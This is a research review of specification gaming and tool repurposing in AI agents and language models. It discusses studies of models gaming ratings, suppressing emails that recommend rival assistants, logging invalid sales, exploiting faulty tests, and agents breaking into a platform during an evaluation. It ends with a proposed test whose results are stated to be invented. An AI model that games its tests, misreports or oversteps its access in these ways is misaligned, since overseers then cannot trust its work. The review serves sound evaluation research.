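Here $a$ is the strength of the output and $f$ is its average frequency over 20 readings, taken within 2 milliseconds. The lowest and highest readings are $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, and $k$ is a constant. A circuit did best with a strong, steady output close to the target frequency. At 60 Hz or below, only the strength counted. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so Layzell had to give credit for any output, even noise, to get evolution started.

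Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly, but their output fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals stayed steady just long enough to earn a good score. The tracks on the circuit board, which are there to connect components, served as the aerial.

Other circuits came to depend on laboratory equipment. In earlier experiments, circuits stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope used to measure them, because current was flowing to earth through it. Some of the new oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

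Bird and Layzell compare the radio to the evolution of the mammalian ear, in which a bone that was once part of a fish's gills now transmits sound. In both cases, an existing part took on a new function without anyone having the idea. An engineer might overlook the tracks as a possible aerial because their usual function is so familiar, but the algorithm had no information about usual functions, so it could not be subject to functional fixedness.

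### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

Dharna and colleagues sort cases of specification gaming into two overlapping groups. In one, the scoring rule is flawed, and an agent can exploit it while using the environment as its designers expected. In the other, the scoring rule may be fine, but the environment allows something the designers didn't foresee.

In some experiments, agents learning to fight in the video game StarCraft II earned points for damaging enemy units' shields, which recharge over time. The agents learned to let the shields recover and damage them again instead of finishing off the enemy. In other experiments, without these extra points, the agents learned to run out of the area in which the researchers' software controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over and fought fairly well for them.

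*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives formal definitions that help to separate the two kinds of flaw. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the total reward that an agent can expect under the scoring rule $R$ if it follows the strategy $\pi$. Two scoring rules $R$ and $R'$ are *hackable* if there are strategies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{R'}(\pi') > J_{R'}(\pi).$$

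In other words, the two rules rank the two strategies in opposite order. If $R$ is the rule the designers wrote and $R'$ is what they want, an agent can raise its score by doing something they like less. The paper defines *model exploitation* in the same way, but keeps the scoring rule fixed and compares two accounts of how actions change the world. In hide-and-seek, these could be the simulator's physics, under which riding a box is an excellent strategy, and the physics the designers had in mind, under which it is useless.

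Real cases are often harder to classify. Dharna and colleagues list the radio under flawed environments, but the radio depended on both kinds of flaw. The laboratory had to contain radio signals, and the scoring rule had to accept 2 milliseconds of steadiness as success. They acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy and that a case's category can depend on how the researchers fixed the problem.

An agent can exploit either kind of flaw without repurposing a tool. For example, one agent learning to play Pokémon Red earned points for seeing new images on the screen. It stayed in the starting town, where moving water and flowers kept changing the picture. It had found an unintended source of points but hadn't put any object to a new use.

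The clearest case of repurposing in the collection involves a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnets. A neural network learned to keep the plasma stable by using magnetic coils that were there for a different purpose. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, said in an interview that the physicists were very surprised it worked. He said a human engineer would never have used the coils this way because it put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to do it again, and the network was retrained without access to those coils. The engineers may have missed this use partly because the strain gave them a good reason not to look for it.

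### What case reports can show

A well-documented case shows that a behaviour can occur, which is useful when designers have assumed it can't, but it doesn't show how often. Researchers remember and retell surprises, and few write up the runs in which nothing odd happened. Dharna and colleagues were looking for surprises, so their 26 cases are not a representative sample.

Retelling can also remove the few numbers that exist. The retold account of the radio describes a circuit that scored almost perfectly and turned out to be a receiver, but it omits the ten runs that produced real oscillators. The original paper says only that "some" circuits picked up radio signals, so readers can't work out a rate from it either.

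A case report often contains little information about how the system found its solution. The agents had practised for about 91 billion time steps, at 240 steps per game, before seekers began riding boxes. Moneypenny the cockatoo, by comparison, had at most two hours of failures before her first working hook. By the end of training, a seeker could ride a box in an arena it had never seen before, and someone who watched only that game might think the agent had just had an insight.

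A search that large can find a useful action by accident, and training then makes the action more common. The seekers' discovery wasn't pure luck, since they already knew how to use ramps and move boxes, but it differs from working out on a single visit to an unfamiliar arena that a box can be ridden.

Evidence from incidents outside the laboratory has the same limits. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR found that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Such an incident can be very important, but it does not show how often similar agents would do the same.

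### Eight chances to game a task

To estimate how often models game specifications, researchers have to give many models the same tasks under the same conditions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses eight settings built for this purpose.

In the customer service setting, the model has to give each customer a link for rating its performance. It is gaming the ratings if it leaves out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. In the email setting, the model decides which messages its user should read. Some messages recommend a different email assistant, and others recommend a different assistant for Slack, a workplace chat app. The researchers compare how often the model tells the user to ignore each kind. In the sales setting, the model can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

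In the data-entry setting, one task is missing its instructions, and the model games the task by making up an answer. Two programming settings, one easy and one hard, each include a faulty test that a correct program would fail. The last two settings are multiple-choice questions in which, according to the prompt, a wrong or undesirable answer will score well.

All the leading models in the study gamed their tasks at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 least often. These models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

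The more lasting result is that models gamed more often after reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, before and after this training taught them to reason through problems such as mathematics and code. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a 32% rise would take a rate of 10% to about 13%. The smallest increase was in a pair where the "before" model had already learned to imitate other models' reasoning. In the other three pairs, the rate rose by at least 56%.

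This is good evidence that reasoning training makes gaming more common, at least in these model families, but weak evidence that it makes models better at discovering unintended affordances. The researchers made the exploits easy so that they could compare weak and strong models' tendency to use them. In the multiple-choice settings, the prompt even reveals the exploit.

The design doesn't entirely remove the effect of capability, however. Before reasoning training, some models struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings, such as data entry, so they never reached the point where they could game them. Part of the increase may therefore come from models becoming able to reach the exploit. This could matter for the programming and data-entry settings, where gaming rose by 301% on average, compared with 43% in the other five.

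The researchers also told models not to use the exploit. This reduced gaming for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. Gaming fell close to zero in the sales setting, but the instruction had less effect in the programming settings. Most models could evidently avoid invalid sales when told to, so their earlier behaviour wasn't due to an inability to tell valid sales from invalid ones.

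A model that satisfies a faulty test may be interpreting the test as what the user wants. To reduce this ambiguity, the researchers usually gave models a command to stop without submitting a program. They also point out that in most settings at least one model had a low rate of exploiting the tests, which suggests the intended behaviour wasn't too hard to recognise.

The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) concludes that the main uncertainty is whether models would game tasks under natural conditions, since experiments have already shown that they can. Tests in which the prompt advertises the reward for a wrong answer do little to resolve that uncertainty.

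### Shortcuts in longer tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used more natural tasks. It gave thirteen models jobs such as cleaning data, investigating computer logs and making programs run faster, mostly in several steps and with ordinary software tools. Each job had an honest solution. The instructions didn't mention shortcuts, but the environment allowed some, such as skipping a required step or using information that wasn't meant to be part of the problem.

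Software recorded separately whether the result was correct and whether the model had taken a shortcut. Thaman checked 50 runs that the software had flagged and 50 that it hadn't, and found three errors, all false alarms. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Tasks solved | Shortcut rate, standard tasks | Shortcut rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
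| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but R1-Zero's training relied much more on reinforcement learning. R1-Zero took shortcuts far more often, which is consistent with Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' result. Thaman notes that the two models' training differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

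The harder tasks offered the same shortcuts as the standard ones but took more work to solve honestly, and all 13 models took shortcuts more often on them. Thaman's explanation is that a shortcut becomes more attractive when the honest route is long. The models may also have had more time to come across a shortcut, since successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder tasks and 12 on the standard ones. The results can't show how much each factor contributed to the increase.

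Thaman also ran the tasks in a better-protected environment. On average, the shortcut rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, but models solved almost as many tasks (82.8%, down from 83.2%), so they evidently hadn't needed many of the shortcuts they had been taking.

The smallest rates in the paper are hard to interpret. For each type of job, each model made 60 attempts, ten versions of each of the six steps. It also attempted 35 longer chains of steps across all the types. Even if all 35 chains had belonged to one type, a single shortcut in those 95 attempts would have produced a rate of about 1%. Yet the paper reports a rate of 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on data cleaning and related work. The main text doesn't explain how this is possible, so differences between the models with low rates are best ignored. The gap between 0.6% and 13.9% is much too large for this discrepancy to matter, unless the counts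 have a more serious error.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, warns against combining gaming rates from different tests into one number. It recommends reporting what counted as a case, how many runs were done, whether the model could read the tests or scoring code, and whether the behaviour continued after the loophole was closed. This is sensible because a 13.9% rate on Thaman's tasks would mean something quite different from the same rate in the email setting.

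### Small worlds with a hidden score

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted nine small grid puzzles, the AI Safety Gridworlds, so that language models could play them as text. In five of the puzzles, an observed reward differs from a hidden score that reflects what the designers want. They gave four models the grid, the symbol that represented the model and a list of possible moves, but withheld the goal so that the models would be less likely to recognise a puzzle from their training data.

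This is a useful control for prior exposure, but it also means the models have to infer the task. In one puzzle, a short path crosses a square that reduces the observed reward only while a supervisor is present, but always lowers the hidden score. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. This gap does not show gaming, because the models tended to take the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. An agent exploiting the supervisor's absence would have behaved differently when the supervisor was present.

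In another puzzle, the agent earns points for crossing arrows on a race track, and the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth over one arrow, which the researchers call an exploit. But it averaged only 9.4 on the observed reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.1 by completing laps, so GPT-5-mini's result looks more like poor play than specification gaming.

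Misunderstanding can also produce behaviour that looks safe. A third puzzle measures whether an agent accepts being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook the square that could switch it off for an item to collect and walked into it, so it did very well on the hidden score. Like the cat that opened the latched door, it got the right result without showing that it understood the situation.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to maximise the observed reward. In a much clearer case of gaming, the two largest learned to step back and forth on the race track, which earned about 22 points of observed reward but a hidden score near zero. The researchers attribute this to a lack of exploration, since the models found the loop immediately and never tried a lap. But the laps that Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed earned only about 24 points, so a model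 that discovered them would have gained little by switching.

### Whether creativity leads to gaming

A system can't deliberately exploit a loophole it hasn't found, so systems that are better at finding loopholes should be able to game their tasks in more ways. Dharna and colleagues report supporting evidence from an agent that learned to play the dungeon game NetHack. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Instead, it stayed on the first level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other characters. Eventually a nearby monster would look like the Oracle, and the scoring software would count this as success. The software recorded a success in 40% of the agent's games. Earlier agents had never found the trick, and the researchers suspected that this one found it because it explored more effectively.

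Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found a similar link in models that write code. They rewarded models for passing an incomplete set of tests, then used a complete set to check whether the programs worked. At intervals, they showed a model a finished program and asked whether it was correct, whether it would pass the incomplete tests, and how an incorrect program might pass them.

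The model became good at answering these questions before it regularly exploited the tests, and its answers helped predict how much it would exploit them later. When the researchers removed the related patterns from the model's internal activity, it exploited the tests less, but its ordinary programming ability was largely unaffected. This is fairly strong evidence that understanding a loophole contributes to using it. However, explaining a loophole in a finished program is easier than finding one. Similarly, 4-year-olds can choose a ready-made hook, but most children cannot invent one until much later.

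However, much gaming requires hardly any creativity. Watching flowers, stepping back and forth and skipping a required step are all easy to think of. Gaming can also result from a lack of ability. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' results on tests they could see with their results on hidden tests of the same requirements. Nearly all of them did well on the visible tests. Even the strongest models did worse on the hidden tests, but weaker models' scores fell more. A weak agent may fit its program to the visible tests because it can't build what the user asked for.

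A clever exploit isn't necessarily deliberate either. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives two reasons to think models exploit games on purpose. Some models acknowledge the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them, and a model that has used an exploit once almost always uses it again. The written reasoning is better evidence, because a model could repeat an exploit it first found by accident, as with the cockatoos' hooks.

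Models can also know about a loophole without using it. When Beigi and colleagues began rewarding their model for programs that really worked, it largely stopped exploiting the incomplete tests but could still explain how to do so. When they brought those tests back, it soon started exploiting them again.

Creativity therefore seems to increase the number of exploits available to a system, but it is a poor predictor of how often the system will use them. None of these studies compared models' gaming with their scores on repurposing problems such as those in CreativityBench, which would test the link more directly.

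Claude Opus 4.5 solved more of Thaman's tasks than any other model and took no shortcuts on the standard versions, either because it held back or because it didn't notice them. It took shortcuts in 1.2% of runs on the harder tasks, which offered the same ones, suggesting that it could find at least some of them. To explain the other runs, researchers would need to measure whether the model notices a shortcut separately from whether it is willing to take it.

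## How to build a controlled test of tool repurposing for AI agents

To find out whether an agent missed a shortcut or held back from using it, a researcher has to test the agent on several versions of a task that differ in one respect at a time. Psychologists routinely do this with children and animals, and some now urge people who test AI to do the same.

### What comparative psychologists advise

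Voudouris and colleagues warn against overestimating a system's abilities, as the public did with Clever Hans, and against underestimating them. Their example of underestimation is arithmetic in language models. These models read text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 forms a single token. This causes mistakes in sums such as 100,100,100 + 999,999, and a tester might conclude that the model can't add. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, the published version of their article, notes that models do much better when the software splits numbers into tokens from right to left.

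*Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) draws five principles from research on animals. Researchers should design control conditions to try to refute their own explanation, vary the materials, study how a subject fails as well as how often, distinguish claims about behaviour from claims about what produces it, and fit the task to the subject.

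A draft of *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* describes two animal studies relevant to tests of tool use. In one, chimpanzees learned to choose the picture that matched one they had just seen, and got more than 90% right, but further controls showed that they had memorised 17 separate rules about what to choose when. In the other, pigeons memorised the answers when there were 24 images but switched to a general rule when there were up to 768. A test with only a few puzzles is therefore a poor way to find out whether an agent has a general ability.

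Rane and colleagues also applied their principles to GPT-4o, testing whether it could infer that A is bigger than C if A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. The model answered every simple version correctly. It scored 92% when random strings of letters replaced the names of animals, and 78% when the prompt ranked real animals in the wrong order of size. In the last version, borrowed from animal research, the model chose between two words and was told only whether it was right. It soon mastered the six pairs it practised on, but scored 40% on new pairings of the same words, which is roughly chance.

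They conclude that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, lacked a general ability to make this inference. That may be too strong by their own fifth principle. The last version doesn't state that the words form an order, so the model could reasonably have treated each pair as a separate fact. However, pigeons and macaques manage such tasks without an explanation.

Melanie Mitchell gives similar advice in her NeurIPS lecture, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, and particularly stresses that researchers should challenge one another's explanations. Tests of AI seldom get as much scrutiny as a 2007 experiment in which babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. Nearly all the babies then reached for the helper. Five years later, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When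 they moved the bounce to the other puppet's scenes, babies preferred that puppet instead. The original team objected to details of the new scenes. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

The hardest advice to follow when testing tool repurposing is to fit the task to the subject. Rane and colleagues point out that language models have no direct experience of the physical world, so physical problems can hide reasoning that the models would manage elsewhere. For example, a model may fail to use a rolled-up newspaper as a pole because it misjudges how stiff rolled paper is, not because it lacks inventiveness. A tester can reduce this problem by stating the relevant properties or by using software tools instead of physical ones.

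### Objections to borrowing these methods

Rane and colleagues argue that these methods are worth using on language models because they already work for extremely diverse animals, though they admit that the results might be less interesting than they hope. Some people think language models are still too different from any animal, since they depend so heavily on language and take in so much data. The success of the methods across diverse animals is a better reason to adopt general habits, such as running control conditions, than to adopt any particular task.

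*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) raises a more specific objection. Psychologists choose and score a test's items using data from a particular group of people, and the scores may mean nothing for anyone else. For instance, some personality questionnaires count agreement with half the items towards a trait and agreement with the rest against it. A model that gives the same answer to every item then gets a middling score and looks like an average person.

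Sühr and colleagues want researchers to check for *measurement invariance* before comparing groups. If $X$ is the test result, $\xi$ the underlying trait and $g$ the group, this means that

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y),$$

where $F$ is the distribution of results. In other words, a person and a model with the same amount of the trait should have the same chance of each result. Nobody has shown this for the hook task, so a model that passes it as often as 6-year-olds do can't be said to have a 6-year-old's inventiveness.

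The objection applies less to comparisons between conditions. If a model succeeds more often with familiar objects than with invented ones, that difference is a fact about the model that doesn't depend on human norms. The tester still has to make sure that the conditions differ for a language model only in the intended way. For example, the tokenizer might split an invented name into unusual tokens and cause errors unrelated to tool use.

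Comparative psychology also has weaknesses that AI researchers shouldn't copy. *Replications, Comparisons, Sampling and the Problem of Representativeness in Animal Cognition Research* (Farrar, Voudouris and Clayton, 2021) discusses a task in which animals must reach around a transparent barrier to get food. The median squirrel monkey scored 5% in Kyoto and 60% in St Andrews. If the Kyoto animals had belonged to another species, researchers would probably have reported a species difference. In simulations, some comparisons between poorly sampled groups gave false positives nearly 50% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. According to *Replications in Comparative Cognition* (Farrar, Boeckle and Clayton, 2020), published effects in the field are probably overestimates.

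Someone testing AI can avoid much of this, because running a model on hundreds of tasks is cheap compared with keeping apes. But results from a single prompt and interface may not generalize, much like results from a single laboratory. In Bugaud's tests, changing the interface alone greatly changed one model's success rate.

### Why training data make prior exposure hard to rule out

Bandini and Tennie could ask zookeepers whether a chimpanzee had ever seen scooping, but nobody can give a similar account of everything in a large language model's training data. Researchers have described the hook task in print since 2011 and Betty's wire since 2002, usually with the solution, so a tester should assume that any large model was trained on both tasks and their solutions.

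Changing the details doesn't remove the problem, because a story about someone fishing keys out of a drain with a bent coat hanger contains the whole idea of the hook task without mentioning a tube, a bucket or a pipe cleaner. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls such a text a *semantic duplicate*, meaning that it is worded differently from the test item but learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) similarly points out that fragments of solutions, online discussions and text written by other models can remain after developers delete the exact questions.

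Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises, and for 76% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The filters developers normally use would have missed nearly all of these duplicates. All the filters the researchers tried, applied together, removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

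They then measured how much such duplicates help by training Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 87%, and it rose as much on the half with no duplicates in the training data. Training on texts that merely resembled the problems made little difference.

In a more realistic version, the duplicates made up 5% of the training examples, with four duplicates for each problem in the duplicated half. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than after clean training. For comparison, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training a different model on exact copies of six benchmarks raised its average score by 10.8 points.

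Part of Olmo 3's gain in the realistic version came from the cleanly trained model dropping from 57% to 51%. The evidence that the gains stay within one benchmark is also weak. The comparison test for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored near chance on it throughout, and the MBPP duplicates also improved results on a second programming test. None of these benchmarks involves tools. Still, if the same is true of repurposing puzzles, a model could do better on a new puzzle because it had practised on similar ones, as the small model trained for MM-CreativityBench may have done.

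### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to write new problems and keep them secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, announced an evaluation programme in July 2026 that uses datasets developers can't see. Secrecy keeps the exact problems out of training data, but a secret puzzle about getting a ring out of a drain can still be solved with the familiar coat-hanger trick. People who write new problems also draw on the same tricks that everyone else has read about.

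Another remedy is to hide the object's identity. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a game of twenty questions. The model gets a list of eight possible affordances, asks yes-or-no questions about a hidden object's physical properties, such as its material and shape, and then picks the affordance the object has. It never learns what the object is, so it can't simply recall that knives cut. The best of 15 models succeeded in 45.9% of games, about 20 percentage points below people. Guessing would succeed in 12.5%.

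This rules out recall from the object's name, but it also requires the agent to ask useful questions. The models often asked questions that did little to narrow the choice, so their low scores partly reflect poor questioning. A test can avoid this problem by describing an object with invented properties and letting the agent work with it. Mitchell and Martha Lewis made a comparable change to letter-string puzzles by rearranging the alphabet or replacing letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models tested did substantially worse.

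Giving objects invented properties makes it very unlikely that the model has read the particular solution. The model can still use general knowledge, such as that stiff things are good for pushing, which any solver needs to reason from. Scores may fall simply because strange objects are harder to think about, so the test needs other conditions for comparison.

Searching the training data gives more direct evidence, but only for models with open data. Finding a duplicate is also more informative than finding none, because a search can miss duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's later training data but only 1% of its much larger pretraining data. The AI judge they used to identify duplicates missed 30% of the CodeForces cases in which the training text covered only part of the test problem. For a repurposing puzzle, researchers would also have to decide whether a passage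 about swatting flies with a newspaper counts as a duplicate of a puzzle that involves using one as a pole.

Researchers get the most control by training a model themselves on text they have chosen. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) calls this "controlled rearing", and so far researchers have mainly used it to study grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers removed a grammatical construction from the training text and models still generalised to it. This is close to a latent-solution test, but researchers can be more certain of a model's inexperience than keepers can be of an animal's.

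If a model learns something without direct examples, it must have learned it from related ones. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes a way to find those examples. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, the researchers identified the sentences that seemed to have helped, removed them and retrained the model. As a control, they instead removed an equal number of other sentences, since losing any text might do some harm. The same method could show whether a model's idea of using a newspaper as a pole depends on stories about umbrellas and broom handles.

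These models are small, which is a drawback because a model that a university can afford to train several times may not be able to understand a tool problem at all. Its failure would then provide no evidence about the effect of prior exposure. For the leading commercial models, new problems with invented properties are the most practical choice. Researchers could also run the same problems on an open model and check how often near matches appear in its training set.

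### An example test

The following test was devised for this reference, and all its results are invented. It takes place in a small text simulation, where the agent types commands to look at things, pick them up, change them and use them on one another. In one task, a ball is stuck in the middle of a horizontal pipe, and the agent has to get it out within 20 actions. The room contains a tap and six objects, only one of which can be used to get the ball out.

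In some conditions, that object is a *velm*, a made-up soft cloth that people hang in cupboards to absorb smells. Its description says that it goes stiff when wet but doesn't mention pipes or poles. The agent has to wet the velm and push the ball out with it. In the familiar version, the object is a newspaper, and its description says that it goes stiff when rolled up tightly. Both objects need one step of preparation, and their descriptions are equally helpful.

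| Condition | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Ready-made tool | A stiff pole made for clearing pipes |
| Demonstration | A velm, after reading a log in which another agent wets one and pushes out a ball |
| Familiar object | A newspaper |
| Invented properties | A velm, after an errand in which the agent carries it to another room |
| Prior display of the usual use | A velm, after an errand in which the agent hangs it in a cupboard and the smell goes away |

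The pipe task is one of 200. Each of the others needs its own goal, object and useful property, so that an agent can't solve them all by wetting things. Every run starts with no memory of earlier ones. Some tasks could use software, since language models have more experience with files than with pipes. One example is an invented program for renaming photographs that also happens to sort them by date.

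Before the test, a program should try every combination of actions in the simulation to confirm that only the intended object works. This avoids a problem with CreativityBench, which could count a workable answer as wrong. An agent that acts at random should also take the test, because 20 actions may be enough to solve some tasks by luck.

### What the differences between conditions would mean

Trials with a ready-made tool test whether the agent understands the goal, can work the simulation and recognises a suitable object. The choice between a hook and a straight pipe cleaner served a similar purpose in Beck and colleagues' first experiment. An agent that fails these trials has a problem with the task itself, so its failures in other trials would provide little evidence about repurposing. Half of these tools should have invented names. If the agent does worse with those, unfamiliar words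 are part of its difficulty.

The demonstration shows whether the agent can carry out the whole solution once it knows what to do. If the agent succeeds with the pole but fails after the demonstration, it probably has trouble with the preparation or with following the log. If it succeeds after the demonstration but fails with the invented properties, it has an innovation gap like the children's, because it can carry out the solution when shown but doesn't think of it on its own.

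Success with the newspaper but not the velm would suggest that earlier exposure matters. The model may have read about using newspapers as poles, or may know more about newspapers than the description includes. To separate these explanations, a tester could describe the newspaper in full without naming it. If success stayed high, the model evidently didn't need the name to find the use.

Comparing the last two rows of the table measures functional fixedness. In both, the agent knows what a velm is for and has handled one, but it has just seen the velm do its usual job only in the last row. If the agent succeeds less often in that row, the drop is the effect of seeing the velm do that job. The two errands are more alike than the two groups' experiences were in Ebel and colleagues' experiment with the hose.

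A drop after the display would resemble fixedness in people but might have a different cause. The errand stays in the text the model reads before each action, so the model may just be continuing the pattern. Rane and colleagues suggest the label "functional" for behaviour that looks like an ability when its mechanism is unknown, such as meerkats "functionally" teaching their pups by bringing them injured prey. But "functional fixedness" already has another meaning, so it would be clearer to report a display effect without claiming a cause.

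The log shows how the agent reached the solution, which success rates can't show. If the agent wets the velm at once and takes it to the pipe, it probably worked out the solution from the description. If it first wets the newspaper, the sponge and the candle, it is searching. In a useful variant, the velm is stiff when dry and goes limp when wet, so an agent that wets things out of habit will spoil its tool.

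### How precise the result would be

Suppose the agent succeeds in 70% of the 200 tasks with familiar objects and 25% of the 200 tasks with invented properties, a gap of 45 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the uncertainty of such a difference. Each condition contributes $p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is its success rate and $n$ the number of tasks, so the standard error is

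$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{200} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{200}} = \sqrt{0.00105 + 0.00094} \approx 0.045.$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so the true gap is probably between 36 and 54 points, which is too large to be due to luck with this many tasks.

If each familiar task has an invented twin, as the newspaper has the velm, Miller recommends analysing the difference in scores within each pair. Tasks that are hard in one version tend to be hard in the other, and removing that shared difficulty makes the estimate more precise. A correlation of 0.2 between scores on the twins would narrow the interval from ±8.7 points to ±7.8.

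Smaller effects need more care. If showing the tool's usual use lowered success from 25% to 15%, the same formula would give a drop of 10 points with an interval from 2 to 18. The drop can't exceed 25 points, however strong the effect, so a tester mainly interested in fixedness should choose easier tasks, which leave more room for success to fall.

These calculations assume 200 separate tasks. Running one task 200 times would give a precise success rate for that task, but not for tasks in general. For example, if an agent always solves the same quarter of the tasks and never solves the rest, its success rate across tasks is 25%. But 200 runs of the velm task would give either 0% or 100%, and the usual formula would give a margin of error of zero.

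A mixture of tasks and repeats falls in between. *GYROval* (2026) gives a formula for the *design effect*, the factor by which repetition inflates the variance:

$$1 + \rho(m - 1).$$

Here $m$ is the number of runs per task, and $\rho$ measures how similar runs of the same task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 tasks, ten runs each and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 5.5, so the 200 runs give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The interval around a success rate of 25% widens from ±6 to ±14 percentage points.

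Repeats are still useful because they average out the randomness in a model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, where tasks range evenly from impossible to certain, four runs per task halve the variance, but unlimited runs would remove only two-thirds of it. The rest comes from which tasks the tester happened to choose, and only more tasks can reduce it.

The same problem arises if the 200 tasks are minor variations on 20 ideas. An agent that can free a stuck ball can probably free a stuck cork, so the tester should treat all the stuck-object tasks as one cluster. In one reading test that Miller analysed, allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error.

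NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A claim about tool repurposing is about the wider population, but the 200 tasks aren't a random sample of it, since someone had to think of them. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks were sampled, but not for a designer's preference for certain objects, such as pipes. Having several people write tasks independently would help reduce this bias.

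### When the unusual use is unwanted

So far, using the velm as a pole does no harm, and the agent has no reason to avoid it. To study propensity, the tester can add a condition in which this use is clearly unwanted. In a note, the velm's owner warns that getting it wet even once will ruin it and asks people to keep it dry. The instructions allow the agent to end the task at any time by reporting that it couldn't get the ball out, and state that this is an acceptable result. In the comparison condition, a note of the same length says that water doesn't harm the velm.

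Suppose the agent uses the object in the unusual way in 25% of tasks when the note permits it and in 5% when the note forbids it. The ratio is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2, so forbidding the use prevented about four-fifths of the uses that would otherwise have occurred. Concluding that the agent disobeys a fifth of the time when it notices that it could use the object this way would require two more assumptions.

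To use the velm, the agent has to find the solution and then decide to act on it. Let $f$ be the chance that it finds the solution and $w$ the chance that it goes ahead once it has. With permission, $fw = 0.25$. With the request, $f'w' = 0.05$. Therefore

$$\frac{f'w'}{fw} = 0.2.$$

This ratio isolates the change in willingness only if the request doesn't change how often the agent finds the solution ($f' = f$). It equals $w'$, the chance that the agent goes ahead against the owner's wishes, only if the agent also always goes ahead when it has permission ($w = 1$).

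The request could easily change how often the agent finds the solution. "Keep the velm dry" draws attention to what water does to the velm. If that raised the chance of finding the solution from 25% to 50%, then 5% use would mean that the agent went ahead in only a tenth of the cases where it found the solution. If the request instead made the agent stop considering the velm, and it found the solution in only 10% of tasks, the same 5% would mean that it went ahead half the time, a difference an overseer would want to know about.

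In separate runs, the tester could ask the agent to list, but not carry out, every way of getting the ball out, including ways the owner wouldn't like. Doing this under both notes would give estimates of $f$ and $f'$. These estimates may be too high, because an agent asked to list solutions will probably search harder than one just doing a job. If the agent reasons in writing before it acts, its reasoning in the original runs can serve as a second source, though it may notice something without writing it down.

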